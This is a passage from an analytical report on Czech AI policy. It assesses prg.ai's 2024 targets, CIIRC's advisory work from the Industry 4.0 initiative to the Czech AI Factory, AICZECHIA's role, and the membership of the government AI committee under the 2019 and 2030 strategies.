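The association works with industry partly through teaching. Companies give talks to students on the Minor. In 2025 the automation firm Make explained AI agents, and in 2026 a speaker from Diribet described the incomplete and noisy data that manufacturers work with. The association also works with industry through public programmes. It is a partner in EDIH CTU, the university's digital innovation hub, and in 2024 it joined the Confederation of Industry, CzechInvest and others in launching the Czech National AI Platform, as it announced in *prg.ai newsletter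 #44*.

The original plans for research were more ambitious. Just before the launch, a newspaper report, which Charles University reproduced as *Praha chce být centrem umělé inteligence* (2019), described an open call for up to ten leading scientists from abroad. The city was to provide offices and several flats near the Old Town. The 2019 slides proposed 30 chairs and 70 fellowships, some of them industrial. None of these chairs or fellowships appears in prg.ai's later list of projects or in Kučerová's 2021 summary for the city. A community for foreign researchers in Prague, with events and practical help, does appear. That is useful, but much cheaper than hiring people, and Pěchouček had described attracting the best minds from abroad as the main goal.

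### The targets for 2024

At the launch, the founders set three targets for the country to reach within five years: 5,000 AI researchers and developers, 500 AI graduates, and 50 new firms a year. All three are loosely worded. It is unclear from the press release whether the 500 graduates were an annual figure, but they probably were, since Prague's universities already produced more than 100 a year, according to the same release. Uhlíková gave the first target as 5,000 new jobs, which is much harder to achieve. The goal of 50 new start-ups appears in the slides without a time period.

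No later count uses the same definitions. The closest ones are these:

| Target for 2024 | Closest count | Why it is not comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 AI researchers and developers | 1,014 academic AI researchers, in the 2019 strategy's appendix | Dates from the start of the period and leaves out developers in companies |
| 500 AI graduates | 105 prg.ai Minor certificates in total by October 2025 | The Minor supplements a degree, and most AI graduates never take it |
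| 50 new firms a year | About 370 organisations working on AI in June 2021; more than 500 entries on the Map of Czech AI in May 2026 | Different compilers, and neither total is a count of newly founded firms |

The counts of firms come closest to testing whether the target was met. The first count came from CzechInvest and the second from prg.ai's *Journal*. Taken at face value, they imply a net increase of roughly 26 organisations a year, about half the target. But any closures would hide some of the new firms, and if the later survey searched more thoroughly, growth would look faster than it was. Both lists may also include organisations other than companies. The target could have been met in a good year, but these figures are not evidence that it was met regularly.

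It is not possible to judge, even roughly, how prg.ai has affected the number of AI researchers and graduates. The results it has publicised since 2021 are mostly counts of certificates, enrolments and visitors, which measure its own activity and are weak evidence of the size of the Czech AI workforce. Even with good national figures, it would be hard to isolate prg.ai's effect, because demand for AI specialists rose worldwide after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

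The association acknowledges that the larger ambition has not been achieved. In an interview summarised in its newsletter in June 2026, deputy director Filip Hartmann pointed to a shortage of specialists and the conditions for research and development when discussing why the Czech Republic had not yet become one of Europe's leading AI hubs. In the same newsletter, Kučerová argued that successful countries had connected research, business, investors, government and education rather than relying on one institution or city. Hartmann's answer is more telling because the 2018 study had already identified staffing as the greatest weakness of Czech AI research, and prg.ai set out to fix it.

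### New directors and a new rector

Lukáš Kačena, who had led prg.ai since April 2022, left on 1 February 2026 to become the government's commissioner for AI. Kučerová returned as interim director and began looking for a successor who could represent Czech AI at home and in Europe. The association announced a new director in September, and its website now lists Luděk Šafář in that role.

In autumn 2025, CTU, the university that CIIRC belongs to, elected prg.ai co-founder Pěchouček as rector. *prg.ai newsletter #55* reported the news but wrongly placed his AI centre in the Faculty of Information Technology.

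## CIIRC's advice to ministries from Industry 4.0 to the Czech AI Factory

CIIRC's best-documented work for a ministry was the national Industry 4.0 initiative, which was about factories and came three years before the AI strategy. Vladimír Mařík, then the institute's director, led the team that wrote it for the Ministry of Industry and Trade in 2015 and 2016.

Accounts of CIIRC's "advisory" work since then cover three very different activities. An expert opinion can shape a policy, but a ministry can ignore it. A seat on an official body lets its holder learn of decisions early, and sometimes vote on them. Running a state-backed programme brings money and regular contact with officials, but no say over policy. CIIRC's people have done all three, but have been least successful at getting seats.

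### The Industry 4.0 initiative

Minister Jan Mládek wrote in his foreword to a short first version, published by the Ministry of Industry and Trade (2015), that he had initiated the document himself. He presented it at the Brno engineering fair on 15 September 2015. *Průmysl 4.0 startuje v České republice* (2015), a press release from the Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR), confirms that Mařík led the expert team and that four members of the Confederation's board belonged to it.

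The full version of *Národní iniciativa Průmysl 4.0* (Mařík, Bunček and colleagues, 2016) is dated 3 February 2016. Its opening page states that the team worked "under the leadership" of Mařík and identifies him as director of CIIRC. This is stronger evidence of a link to CIIRC than there is for the 2019 strategy.

However, it is evidence of Mařík's leadership more than of CIIRC's authorship. Only four of the 74 people listed belong to CIIRC: Mařík, Hynek Beran, Jiří Kubalík and Pavel Vrba. Six belong to the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, including Jan Šedivý, who had links to CIIRC by 2018. The Confederation's people led five of the eleven working groups and helped write almost half of the text, according to Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR's *Česká cesta Průmyslu 4.0* (2016). The experts worked without pay from mid-2015.

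The ministry submitted the initiative to the government, which approved it on 24 August 2016 (CIIRC CTU, *The Czech Government approved the National Initiative Industry 4.0*, 2016). The effect of the approval is less clear. The document contains 158 recommendations, but in February the Confederation had complained that it lacked a procedure for carrying them out, and was pressing the ministry to finish an action plan.

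CIIRC stood to benefit from some of its own recommendations. The team wanted the state to rebuild applied research around a network of national centres and testbeds, which are experimental production lines for trying out new methods in nearly real conditions. It described cybernetics and AI as the intellectual and technological core of the industrial revolution under way. It also wanted the Technology Agency to play a major part in the funding, at a time when Mařík chaired the agency's research board and the agency's own chair and vice-chair were among his co-authors. Mařík and colleagues list all these posts openly, and experts who can advise a country on automation usually work in the field themselves.

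### The centres that followed

On 4 September 2017, a year after the government's approval, the founding partners signed a memorandum setting up the National Centre for Industry 4.0 at CIIRC, and the institute presented its testbed the same day, according to CIIRC CTU's *Začátek akademického roku ve znamení slavnostního startu tří významných aktivit* (2017).

The centre is a platform on which universities and companies work together, though its name makes it sound like a state body. Mařík himself says in slides for the institute's tenth anniversary that it receives no public subsidy (Mařík (2023), in *CIIRC CTU 10 Years Anniversary*).

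The Technology Agency funded the National Competence Centre for Cybernetics and Artificial Intelligence from 2019 and dissolved it in December 2022, after what Mařík called a non-transparent evaluation. His slides give inconsistent figures for the money involved: €9 million, €12.2 million and half a billion crowns (roughly €20 million). He also complained that the Ministry of Education had ruled out new large research infrastructures for six years and had postponed a decision on grants that CIIRC needed to keep its best teams.

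Mařík was an interested party, and the agency may have had good reasons. He had chaired its research board in 2016 and was still a member in 2020, but his standing as an adviser evidently did not protect the institute's funding.

### AICZECHIA asks for a role

The academic platform AICZECHIA, which Mařík led when it started in January 2019, had a better claim than CIIRC to represent Czech AI research as a whole. In March 2019 the university's news service described AICZECHIA as the Ministry of Industry and Trade's partner in preparing an AI action plan, presumably the strategy (ČVUT). The platform held its first regular plenary meeting on 21 March, three days after the ministry finished its full draft, so any contribution to that draft came from earlier, less formal work.

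AICZECHIA most likely supplied, or at least began, the academic half of the data in the strategy's appendix. ČVUT reported that AICZECHIA had counted almost 900 people in academic AI research, and a later government document cites a survey in which the platform counted about 950 experts and more than 400 doctoral students. These totals are close to those in the appendix.

The platform met at CIIRC on 17 June 2019, after the government had approved the strategy. Its members called for the country to present a united front on AI, with a clear vision and the government's support, and said they wanted to become the state's academic partner in carrying out the strategy. Veronika Kramaříková, who headed the ministry's strategy department, described the support available for AI projects at the meeting. She agreed that a united front was needed and said the country could not build the European centre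 of excellence without one. In its press release on the meeting, CIIRC does not report that she offered the platform a formal role.

At this meeting, Mařík proposed Jan Černocký of Brno as his successor. He said he wanted a strong figure who could represent the whole field, and he hoped for a consensus between basic and applied research and between Prague and the rest of the country. A successor from Brno would have helped bring Prague and the other regions together, since a platform that met at CIIRC under its scientific director could easily look like a Prague project.

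It is unclear whether the members elected Černocký. The platform survived, and its leadership returned to CIIRC. Josef Šivic has headed it since 2022, according to CIIRC CTU's *Czech AI Award for research and development goes to Josef Šivic* (2023), which also describes him as an active advocate of state support for research.

### Who sat on the AI committee

By the time AICZECHIA made its request, the government had assigned the formal roles. It put the deputy prime minister, who was also industry minister, in charge of the 2019 strategy and gave him a 20-member AI committee, made up mostly of ministers' deputies and heads of state agencies. Universities shared one seat, which the government did not reserve for CTU or CIIRC. Day-to-day work went to an executive committee of four state officials: the minister, his deputy for digitisation, the state secretary for European affairs and the commissioner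 for the European AI centres (Vláda České republiky).

The Academy of Sciences was better represented, with seats for its chair and the director of its Institute of State and Law. The institute's lawyers had worked on the 2018 study, and the institute also co-led the chapter on law and ethics, so its advice did lead to a formal position. The Faculty of Electrical Engineering's AI Centre had also worked on the study but received no comparable position.

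The bodies in charge of each chapter were also supposed to convene working groups of interested parties. CIIRC researchers could have joined these groups, and doing so may have mattered more than sitting on a committee of 20.

The 2030 strategy, which replaced the 2019 one in 2024, changed the committee's membership.

| Organisation | Place under the 2019 strategy | Place under the 2030 strategy |
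|---|---|---|
| Universities | One member | No seat of their own |
| Academy of Sciences | Its chair, and the director of the Institute of State and Law | One member, and two institutes as non-voting guests |
| Confederation of Industry | One member | One member |
| AICZECHIA | None | Non-voting guest |
| prg.ai | None | Non-voting guest, in a place shared with Brno.AI |
| CIIRC | None | None |

AICZECHIA thus got part of what it had asked for in 2019. A permanent guest hears what ministries are planning and can object, but the committee chair appoints and dismisses the guests (Government of the Czech Republic). Universities lost their only full seat. Šivic headed AICZECHIA when the new rules came in, so he or a colleague may well have taken its place, in which case someone from CIIRC would have attended the meetings. The rules reserve the place for the platform, though, so it could equally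 send someone from Brno or Plzeň.

### The making of the 2030 strategy

The ministry consulted much more widely on the 2030 strategy than on the first one, which it had three months to prepare. It set up a working group under the AI committee, with experts from ministries, companies, non-profit organisations and universities, and held drafting meetings on particular topics. On 24 May 2023 the Aspen Institute and prg.ai ran two round tables for scientists and industry. A public consultation that summer drew 517 responses, and in February 2024 officials discussed their plans with experts from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Britain.

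CIIRC's researchers could have contributed at several of these points, but AICZECHIA's part is easier to trace. In 2023 the platform wrote an analysis of the state and prospects of Czech AI research, which the ministry used to assess the country's strengths and weaknesses. AICZECHIA also worked with the Technology Centre Prague on a study of research funding, which found that public funders had spent CZK 11.44 billion on projects involving AI since 2017. Only about 2 billion of this went to basic research on AI and a similar amount to applied research. The rest went to projects that did not focus mainly on developing the technology.

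The ministry concluded that public support was insufficient and that the country risked losing its research potential quickly. It listed the lack of dedicated long-term funding first among the weaknesses. Researchers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Mařík made much the same complaint in his anniversary slides in May 2023. This is the best evidence that a CIIRC-led body influenced the text of either strategy, because the ministry names AICZECHIA's work among its sources. Some forty teams belonged to the platform, and it is unknown how much of that work Šivic or others at CIIRC did.

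In its overview of Czech research, the ministry lists CTU among the universities active in AI but does not mention CIIRC. It mentions the National Centre for Industry 4.0 without saying where the centre is based.

### CIIRC and AI regulation

CIIRC has been much less visible on regulation than on industry and research funding. Its most substantial contribution to regulation is probably still the Industry 4.0 initiative, for which Mařík's team wrote chapters on the security of critical systems, technical standards and changes to the law. That was eight years before the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they go on sale.

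The evidence on the Act itself consists of a panel and some remarks in the media. In mid-2024 Šedivý spoke on a panel about how legislation affects AI research and innovation. The other speakers were Lucie Schaffelhoferová of the Ministry of Industry and Trade, Petr Kuchtík of the national cybersecurity agency and Jan Kleindienst of the company MAMA AI. They talked mainly about EU legislation and its likely effect on Czech law. *prg.ai newsletter #44* introduces Šedivý only as a representative of CTU and does not report what he argued. The panel put a CIIRC researcher in direct contact with officials who work on AI policy, but speaking at an event is a weak form of advice that nobody has to act on.

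Tomáš Mikolov, a machine-learning researcher at CIIRC, has argued for ethical frameworks for AI development and wants Europe to encourage innovation while protecting society's values. He also discussed regulation in The Recursive's 2023 interview *CEE Journey to AI Excellence*. These appear to be his personal views, not the institute's.

Any formal comments that CIIRC or its staff have sent on the Act, or on the Czech law that implements it, have attracted little attention. The Faculty of Electrical Engineering was at least as visible in 2024, when Jakub Mareček of its AI Centre published a newspaper commentary on what the Act would require of Czech companies. The Confederation of Industry, the Czech National AI Platform and partners from other countries in the region have gone further and appointed a joint ambassador in Brussels, Jan Kavalírek, to lobby for less bureaucracy in AI. prg.ai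 announced the appointment in *Industry and Research in Central and Eastern Europe Speak with One Voice*.

### The innovation hub and the Czech AI Factory

CIIRC has been strongest at running programmes. EDIH CTU, the successor to the innovation hub that CIIRC hosted in 2019, was just starting in May 2023, when Mařík presented it as one of CIIRC's own activities, although it carries the university's name. Such hubs offer tests of new technology, train staff and help firms look for investors. EDIH CTU worked with prg.ai and an association of small businesses on one workshop, where participants toured CIIRC's testbed (*prg.ai newsletter #42*).

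CIIRC represents CTU in AI-MATTERS, the European testing facility for manufacturing. Mařík's slides list the facility among CIIRC's projects, and the institute hosted the first meeting of the AI-MATTERS assembly in May 2023.

The largest recent programme is the Czech AI Factory, which opened in Ostrava on 12 May 2026. It is the Czech part of a European network that gives companies, researchers and public institutions access to supercomputers and to people who can help them use AI. The EU's supercomputing partnership and the Czech Ministry of Education are splitting the budget of almost CZK 1 billion (€40 million) equally. About half of the total will go towards buying and running a new supercomputer, KarolAIna. VSB – Technical University of Ostrava coordinates the project through its supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations, which describes the partners' tasks in detail (IT4Innovations, 2026).

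Unusually, CIIRC appears here under its own name, separately from the faculty. It is responsible for developing AI services in many fields, cooperating with testbeds and industry, and building up the national AI ecosystem. Petr Kadera, who heads its department of intelligent systems for industry, coordinates the services for manufacturers. Viliam Lisý of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering coordinates the services for public administration and cybersecurity, which are the closest to the work of ministries.

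CIIRC also worked on a bid, led by Přemysl Šůcha, for a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence under a Technology Agency programme. The bid was awaiting evaluation in January 2026, according to CIIRC CTU's *CIIRC staff meeting* (2026). A centre of that name opened on 23 April with six universities and dozens of companies taking part (ČVUT). The name and timing suggest that the bid succeeded, but CIIRC's role in the centre is unclear.

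These programmes matter to the institute because grants provided 72 per cent of its budget in 2025. That budget was about CZK 355 million, down from 501 million in 2022. The institute therefore has a strong reason to advise ministries to spend more on research centres, and perhaps also a reason not to criticise the ministries too loudly, although Mařík's anniversary slides show that he sometimes did so anyway.

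### A commissioner from prg.ai

On 12 January 2026 the government appointed Lukáš Kačena, then director of prg.ai, as its commissioner for AI. His tasks are to promote the use of AI in public administration and to make the country more active in European digital policy. He also wants to support research and speed up the adoption of AI (*prg.ai Leadership Changes*). In May he spoke at the launch of the Czech AI Factory on behalf of the Ministry of Industry and Trade.

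Before taking the post, Kačena worked at prg.ai, where he organised training for officials and strengthened the association's role in policy advocacy. In 2024 he said publicly that the country's AI strategy lacked clear priorities. The ministry he now works for, which coordinates the strategy, was then preparing the 2030 strategy.

CIIRC is linked to Šivic through prg.ai, where he sits on the executive board. The institute's managers held a staff meeting the day after the government's decision, but did not mention the appointment in their published account of it. They singled out Pěchouček's arrival as rector and called his background in AI good news for CIIRC, but warned staff that any support would depend on demonstrable results.
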